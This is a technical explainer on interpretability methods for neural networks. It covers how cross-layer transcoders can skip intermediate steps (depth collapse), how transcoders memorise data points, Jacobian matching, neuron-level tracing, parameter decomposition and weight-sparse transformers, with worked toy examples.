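Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 when they match. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The inputs and neurons all have separate directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

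On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the values are

$$e = \text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1, \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(-1-1-1) = 0$$
$$g = 1, \qquad h = 0, \qquad i = \text{ReLU}(1+0+1+0-1) = 1$$

so the network correctly answers "true". If the last input is 1 instead, $g$ becomes 0 and so does $i$.

The second step depends on the first. If a researcher runs the first layer on (1, −1, 1, −1) and then sets $e$ to zero, the second layer computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes to "false".

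Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. The eight features work as a lookup table:

| Features | When they detect a match | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| Four | One for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true | The right values for the first layer, and "true" for the second |
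| Four | When a particular XOR is false | Corrections that cancel the others' contributions |

On (1, −1, 1, −1), only one feature is active. One of its decoder vectors adds $e = 1$ and $g = 1$ to the first layer's output, and the other adds $i = 1$ to the second layer's output. When the expression is false, two or three features are active and their contributions to $i$ cancel.

A trace back from $i$ therefore goes directly to the inputs. It shows $e$, $g$ and $i$ as three effects of one cause, which implies that suppressing $e$ would leave $i$ at 1. But suppressing $e$ in the original network changes the answer. No check on reconstruction would detect this mistake, because the errors are zero and the graph's replacement and completeness scores would therefore both be perfect.

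Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the two steps. The second transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the answer was "true".

### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

Any cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs some active features in the first layer to reproduce that layer's output. Once a feature is active, it can also write to later layers for little or no extra sparsity penalty, whereas using a new feature in a later layer increases the number of active features. A TopK CLT limits only that number, so it doesn't penalize the additional decoder vectors at all.

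Penalties that depend on decoder length increase only slightly when a feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Concatenated, these vectors have a length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. Under the tanh penalty, the extra vectors may add almost nothing. The lower penalty that lets a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merge repeated features therefore also applies to a feature that skips a step. The result is *depth collapse*, in which early features take over work that the network does later.

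Lookup tables have a limit, however. The AND of two XORs is true for four combinations of inputs, but the AND of 20 XORs is true for over a million. A language model's computations may often be too varied to replace with a table. The limit comes from the size of the dictionary, but current dictionaries have millions of features. The penalty applies only to active features, so a table with a million entries adds little to it if only one or two are active at a time.

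The toy model is better evidence that a CLT can take the shortcut than that sparsity alone causes it to. Over the 16 inputs, an average of 1.25 of the network's own neurons are active, compared with about two of the CLT's features, so the lookup table isn't sparser than the true mechanism by a simple count. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lange and colleagues standardised the activity before training, which gives a silent neuron a nonzero value.

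### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Nobody has a full list of the steps in a real language model, so the evidence for these models is indirect. Lange and colleagues first compared how many features were active in each layer of a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders. They trained both on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, the numbers were similar from layer to layer. This suggests that the imbalance comes from letting CLT features write to later layers, not from the model's own activity.

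*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. One of its CLTs could distribute 360 active features freely among the layers. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, roughly where reconstruction is hardest, so the features weren't simply concentrated in the earliest layers. But layer 3 had 13.8, far more than its low reconstruction error would call for, and layer 36 had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early excess to the same cause, that a feature can write to many later layers but counts only once toward the total. This also explains why the last layers need so few features of their own. They didn't train per-layer transcoders for comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

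Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with a publicly available CLT to graphs built with Google's per-layer transcoders. Their prompts included memorised passages, sentences written for the purpose and text from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from features in each layer. All the layers contributed about equally with the per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

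Even a perfectly faithful CLT would shift some attribution towards the early layers, because merging a repeated feature moves it to the first layer where it appears. The curves don't show how much of the shift comes from this harmless merging and how much from skipped steps. The two dictionaries also came from different groups that used different training methods.

The most concrete case is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains two groups of late features. One promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in lists. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. On this account, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a memorised preference for one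 verb.

In the CLT graph, a feature for saying "sell" connects mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which are active either on particular tokens or all the time. The graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence and used no grammar.

There is fairly good evidence that the verb features are real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Reversing them at 0.7 times their normal strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The acronym experiment needed a stronger intervention, a factor of −5. Reversing the verb features had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the model can't have memorised.

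However, the experiment doesn't show that the CLT lacks these features because of depth collapse. It might have failed to learn them, as any dictionary fails to learn some features. Lange and colleagues also concede that the CLT could be right about the licence, and that the per-layer transcoders could show a step that the model doesn't compute.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a smaller example in their own model. In their per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If it also occurs in the original network, the CLT graph is unfaithful on this point.

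All these examples involve a missing step, so a path with several steps in a CLT graph is probably better evidence that the network reasons in steps than a direct path is evidence that it doesn't. In the Dallas example, interventions confirmed the step through Texas, but the graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. That route might reflect a memorised fact, or the CLT might have shortened a longer route.

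### Transcoders that memorise what the network computes

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but Olah found that they can misdescribe a single one. The example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

Most inputs are zero, and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the right features, one for the positive part of each input and one for the negative part.

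Olah then repeated one particular data point many times in the training data: $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The correct features can handle $p$ perfectly well, but three of them have to be active. The transcoder instead learned a *datapoint feature*, which contributes

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this feature activates at 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$ and outputs exactly $p$. If only one of the three inputs is 1, it has no effect. The three ordinary features shifted so that they weren't active on $p$. The transcoder now needs one active feature on $p$ instead of three, but it has memorised a data point that has no special role in the original layer's computation.

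The mistake becomes visible when an input changes. If the first entry of $p$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the original layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the datapoint feature outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A trace through the datapoint feature would wrongly show each of the three inputs as a cause of all three outputs.

Datapoint features need both repetition and a penalty on active features, and Olah found that the product of the two predicts whether these features form. When the repeated data point made up 5% of the training data, the effect was marginal but present. Olah describes these results as very preliminary, but real dictionaries are trained on text with many repeated passages, including the MIT licence. The CLT's account of the licence could therefore involve this kind of memorisation as well as depth collapse. A feature for a repeated passage is a mistake only if the network itself didn't memorise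 the passage.

### Comparing how the two respond to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix that records how much each output of a layer would change per small change in each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the original layer and the datapoint feature above have the Jacobians

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

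They give the same output at $p$ but have very different Jacobians. *Jacobian matching* adds the squared difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{MLP}-J_{T}\|_F^2$$

Here that is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians would take far too much compute for a large model, so the method multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. The average over many random vectors gives the same penalty up to a constant.

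In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the three inputs stayed slightly distorted. A transcoder might also learn features with very large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature can contribute a lot to the Jacobian while being barely active, so it incurs little L1 penalty. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

Matching the network's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian contains the effect of that feature plus nine smaller effects that come from sharing neurons. Olah would rather leave the smaller effects out of the explanation.

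*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobian of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and that of its transcoder. Nearly all of this agreement came from features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely matched those of a single neuron. The remaining features on their own had a similarity of about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But resemblance to one neuron is an imperfect test, because a real feature could be spread over many neurons or over several layers, and CLTs were designed to handle the latter.

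### Whether the difference matters

The disagreement is partly about what readers want from a graph. Merging a chain of Copenhagen features into one node makes the graph easier to read, and few people would call the result a false explanation. But a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same in a CLT as one that skips the layers in between.

Lange and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by stopping the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier result, as in the XOR network. Comparing the directions a layer reads and writes also helps. A layer that reads "Copenhagen" and writes in a nearly perpendicular direction, such as "Denmark", isn't just amplifying its input. By this standard, merging the Copenhagen features is harmless,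 but dropping their exchange with Denmark may not be.

Another reply is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. A one-step version of the XOR network shows how it could. The neuron ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) outputs 1 on (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Four such neurons, one for each input on which the original outputs 1, match the original on all 16. But on (2, −1, 1, 1), an input outside the training set, the original has $e = 2$ and outputs 1, while the one-step version outputs 0. Lange and colleagues didn't report such a test for their trained CLT, and it would have made their case stronger.

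Pruning, a different way of finding circuits, can also badly misdescribe a model's computation. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes an experiment in which a small model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. An algorithm pruned the model down to the parts needed for the task, using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person gives the same answer as choosing the one that matches the first.

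When both people had the same gender, the full model still assigned the correct pronoun a probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits assigned it almost none, so they can't have been computing the pronoun the way the model does. Attribution graphs are probably less prone to this failure because their pruning doesn't directly optimise performance on the task, but nobody seems to have searched systematically for cases where it occurs.

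A trace can predict the output correctly on every input and still misdescribe how the model computes it. For example, a program can multiply two numbers by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, and the answers will always agree. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model works through intermediate steps, or who plans to edit one of them, but not to someone who only wants to predict the answers. Ameisen and colleagues' definition covers this case because it depends on how the model responds to internal changes, and changing a running total would affect the two programs differently.

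An awkward explanation can still be faithful, though. Olah distinguishes between a transcoder that captures the wrong mechanism and one that captures the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way. The lookup table features for addition may be an example of the latter. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues consider the feature for 6 + 9 accurate in a sense, but they think it misses a geometric structure that would let a few simple operations replace many separate entries. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. In Goodfire's study of wars and dates, one feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. That feature could be one piece of a general "greater than" rule, or a special case that the original network doesn't have.

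### Attempts at a remedy

The most obvious fix for depth collapse is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers incurs the same penalty as nine features. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising option but hadn't tried it. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. This may be because the penalty's tanh function is already close to 1 for a strongly active feature with one decoder vector, so increasing the length inside it changes almost nothing. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder vector separately and adding the results would be a better test.

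Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, a CLT could still merge short runs of repeated features, but it couldn't jump from layer 0 to the output. Training would also take much less compute, because an 80-layer model would need at most 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240. Steps within the five layers could still disappear, and Lange and colleagues hadn't tested this idea either.

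Researchers could also force every layer to have the same number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues trained such a CLT as a baseline, and its reconstruction error was only slightly higher than with free allocation (27.6% against 27.1%). But its early features can still write to later layers, and the experiment didn't measure faithfulness. The equal allocation also had a lower replacement score, 0.58 against 0.62. Choosing dictionaries by this score is risky because shorter paths raise it, even if they are shorter because the CLT has skipped steps.

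Shabalin and Piotrowski tried starting each feature's encoder vector in per-layer transcoders at the direction of a neuron. In one comparison, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. But in a comparison of transcoders with 32 active features, it raised the similarity between the Jacobians only from 0.225 to 0.238. Doubling the number of active features without changing the starting point raised the similarity more, to 0.276.

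More active features would help because a small change in the input can move a transcoder's output only along the decoder vectors of its active features. With 32 active features, the output can move in at most 32 directions, far fewer than the original MLP's output can.

Lindsey and colleagues get around this limit by replacing features with *sparse linear transforms*. Like a feature, each transform is active only under certain conditions, but an active transform multiplies the layer's input by a matrix instead of adding a fixed vector. In the 18-layer model, these transforms matched the original's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Transcoders also became less faithful to the layer's computation as they grew, even though a larger dictionary can reconstruct the layer's output more accurately. The transforms' faithfulness stayed more stable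 with size.

The disadvantage is that a transform has no fixed output direction, so a graph needs SAE features as its nodes and transforms as edge labels. Lindsey and colleagues found clear roles for some transforms in such graphs but couldn't interpret others.

None of these methods has yet been shown to produce a CLT that keeps a real model's intermediate steps. Anyone tracing Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B can trace the same output with per-layer transcoders and with a CLT. If the per-layer graph has a step that the CLT graph lacks, they can then suppress that step in the original model and see whether the answer changes.

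## Whether other ways of dividing the network avoid the failures

If a failure comes from the dictionary of learned features, it should disappear when researchers trace the network through different units. They have tried using the network's own neurons and pieces of its weight matrices as the units. They have also traced networks trained from the start to have few connections.

### Tracing through neurons

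Researchers moved away from neurons partly because neuron circuits looked far too large. In the verb-agreement tests on Pythia-70M, for example, they had many times more nodes than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons like this counted the wrong things as neurons. These comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not the activations of the neurons inside the layer. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to use individual neurons for individual purposes during training. No similar pressure applies to the entries of the layer's output.

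Arora and colleagues repeated the verb-agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did, but relevance propagation removed this difference. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and removing only those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, while the neuron circuits had none.

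This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that neurons did much worse than transcoders when they removed the weak activations, but the two experiments measured different things. Ameisen and colleagues kept the most active neurons and tested how well they could replace the MLP layers in general. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the most influence on one choice between two verb forms, so they didn't need to keep neurons that were strongly active for unrelated reasons. Both results can be right, but Arora and colleagues' result is more relevant to tracing a single output. They also point out that Anthropic didn't report running its tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features, which would have been a more direct comparison.

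They then traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match the ones Anthropic found with a CLT in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing each group changed the model's top answer in the expected way, except for the group representing the general idea of a state, which had no effect. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name other state capitals. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 similar questions they tried.

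The diagram is about as easy to read as the hand-made CLT ones, but it leaves out more than 230 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 others by hand. Some labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

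Tracing through neurons instead of learned features removes the error nodes, because the neurons together compute the MLP's output exactly. A researcher can put a pruned neuron back and trace it further, which isn't possible with an error node. Neurons also can't skip steps the way CLT features can, because each neuron writes only to its own layer's output. Using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, so there is no sparsity penalty to cause absorption.

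However, the edges are less reliable than those in a transcoder graph. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities computed from its input, and the relevance rules divide the credit between them by convention. The attention patterns are still frozen. A trace of a single prompt also still omits silent causes, because an inactive neuron gets no credit, so finding them takes a second prompt.

### Whether a neuron has one job

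A neuron graph is useful only if its neurons have meanings. A neuron can do different things when its activation is positive and when it is negative, so preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted the two signs, called *neuron poles*, separately. From these audits, Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

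These percentages depend on how the auditors treat weak activations and what they count as one function. For example, one neuron is strongly active on text about the Titanic and weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. An audit tool also found apparently unrelated uses for it, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool didn't detect because it analyzed only the words before each activation. When Cammarata examined some sets of neurons more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

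Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to neurons growing related offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The image neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard example of superposition, may simply detect V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

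Cammarata also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with more modern architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. This is good evidence that the problem in InceptionV1 was its architecture rather than a shortage of neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more things.

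The 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons automatically succeeded for only 1.7% of them. The newsletter thezvi warns against comparing that figure directly with the later 90%. The two figures come from different models, and it is easier for a neuron to qualify as having one main job than to have an explanation that predicts its activity. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Since the network hasn't changed, most of the apparent improvement must come from the new tools and the new standard.

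Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the example neurons still look polysemantic. "Detects V shapes" may be a correct and unified description of a neuron, but in a graph tracing why a classifier answered "car", it doesn't show whether the neuron was responding to a car or a cat. Nanda also worries that understanding most of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron might play a different role in combination with others.

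Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use a definition that suits tracing better. They group a neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, so two texts that look unrelated can fall in the same group. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs (the experts). Most of its neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

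They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A harder test used simulated activations, based on the descriptions, to repair the damage from ablating a neuron. This undid 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neurons are strongly active.

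A neuron's description can still omit what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on when it is active, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so each part of a long trace may still be readable.

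Larger models make the length problem worse. Tigges and colleagues found that they could zero the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number rose with size in all four conventional model families tested.

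Predicting text in general requires these neurons, but a trace of one output can use far fewer, as the Dallas circuit shows. Still, the numbers help explain why Ameisen and colleagues preferred a dictionary. Their largest CLTs had at most a few hundred active features per token, although they reproduced the models less accurately. Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, someone still has to find a short explanation among thousands of them.

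### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights into parts and finds which ones it needs for each token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $U_cV_c^\top$, called a *subcomponent*, reads its input along the direction $V_c$ and writes along the direction $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. The matrix $\Delta$ is what remains of the weight matrix after subtracting the subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

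A separate small network estimates the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). Training then weakens the subcomponents by different amounts and checks whether the output stays the same:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A subcomponent with causal importance $g_c = 1$ stays at full strength, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength from zero to full. One part of the loss uses randomly chosen strengths $m_c$. Another searches for the permitted strengths that damage the output most, hence the name *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). A third penalises high causal importance, so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on each token.

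Testing many combinations matters because the effects of different subcomponents can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once could therefore omit both from the explanation. VPD also tries removing only one, which changes the logit by 3, so both count as important.

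The same requirement might reveal silent causes. When Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, the weights that suppress its "can't answer" response should count as important, because removing only those weights would allow that response to occur. But Bushnaq and colleagues worked with a small model that wasn't trained as an assistant, so this is untested.

The requirement should also prevent feature splitting. For example, a network might have one mechanism for dogs, while the decomposition has separate copies of it for poodles and terriers. If the terrier copy also responds to poodles, switching it on or off changes the output on text about poodles, so it can't count as unimportant there. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than in transcoders.

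Another penalty discourages a subcomponent from combining unrelated jobs. Each token where a subcomponent is fully needed adds an amount that grows with the logarithm of how often that subcomponent is needed overall. Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs, each on 50 tokens. Leaving out a constant factor, the penalty is $100\log_2 101 \approx 666$. If two subcomponents do one job each, the total falls to $2\times 50\log_2 51 \approx 567$.

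Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token.

With all the subcomponents at full strength and $\Delta$ removed, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the subcomponents with any causal importance raised it to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after 11.8% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents leave out much of what it learned in the rest of its training.

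The adversarial test is less encouraging. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions had almost nothing in common. The decomposition therefore doesn't meet the strict requirement that every permitted combination should leave the output unchanged, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

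How VPD compares with transcoders depends on the training objective. When each method used its standard objective, VPD reproduced the model better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although transcoders did worse than VPD when the test differed from their training objective. VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features. There's no sign yet that VPD gives shorter explanations, since 205 parts per token is a lot for a four-layer model.

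The method's biggest advantage may be in attention, because it splits the query and key matrices in the same way as the other matrices. A pair of subcomponents, one from each matrix, can then explain part of an attention score. For example, one query subcomponent is active on some forms of verbs such as "to be", and together with one key subcomponent it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Many subcomponents span several heads, so researchers don't have to assume that heads are the right units.

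VPD also makes it harder for a trace to skip a step, because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and can't write directly to a later layer's output, as a CLT feature can. However, the network that estimates causal importance could in effect supply part of an answer by switching off some subcomponents and not others. Leaving unimportant subcomponents on in some of the tests limits this, but the adversarial results show that it doesn't fully prevent it.

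### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new networks that are easier to interpret, rather than dividing an existing one (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it difficult to spread a concept across many entries.

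Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was held at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss on their training text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

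The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. This signal determines which mark the model writes. The circuit explains both where the head looks and what it copies, so researchers don't have to freeze the attention pattern.

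Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average leads a later head to classify the list as nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. With invented numbers, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a failure on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

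The bracket circuit is less tidy than its description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work to understand. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

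A small circuit can also be wrong. The pruned pronoun circuits that failed when both people had the same gender came from work on weight-sparse models, and Gao and colleagues agree that setting nodes to their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Using averages does have an advantage when a neuron is a silent cause, meaning it has to stay off for the model to answer correctly. Replacing the neuron with its average turns it partly on, so the pruning should keep it in the circuit. The published circuits don't show whether this works reliably.

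Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Increasing the total number of weights improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

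They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with *bridges*, which translate each model's activity into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. In the sparse model, they found an entry of the residual stream that represents the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, the probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

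The bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls the choice of quotation mark, but this doesn't show that the dense model reaches the choice by the same steps, so the sparse model's circuit may explain only the sparse model. Individual weights do look different in the two kinds of model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M.

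### Which failures remain

No method does best on everything, which may be why Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to combine several. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he suggests parameter decomposition for attention and another kind of dictionary for the residual stream. He describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable.

The table compares each method with a transcoder graph. The last column applies only to networks trained to be sparse, and every entry in it would be "untested" for a dense network explained through bridges.

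| Failure | Neurons | Parameter decomposition | Weight-sparse networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained remainder | removed | reduced | removed |
| Silent causes | unchanged | untested | untested |
| Frozen attention | unchanged | reduced | removed |
| Skipped steps | removed | reduced | reduced |
| Unreadable size | unchanged | unchanged | reduced on simple tasks |

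## Whether a single explanation exists and how hard it is to find

Changing the units of a trace removes some of its failures, and better training might fix an unfaithful dictionary. But even with perfect units, several explanations may fit the evidence equally well, and finding a good one may take more computation than anyone has available. Formal results exist for both problems, though most concern tiny networks or worst cases.

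### Several explanations of one network

These two formulas both compute XOR:

$$(a \text{ OR } b)\ \text{ AND NOT }\ (a \text{ AND } b)$$
$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b)\ \text{ OR }\ (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

| $a, b$ | $a$ OR $b$ | $a$ AND $b$ | Upper formula | $a$ AND NOT $b$ | $b$ AND NOT $a$ | Lower formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
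| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas agree on every input, so a network's outputs can't show which one it uses. Their intermediate values differ, so looking inside should help, but it doesn't always settle the matter. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, whose output counts as true if it is above 0.5:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

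The hidden neurons match the intermediate steps of the lower formula. The output step looks like OR, but reading it as another XOR also fits the network's activity on every input. OR and XOR differ only when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1, which never happens in this network.

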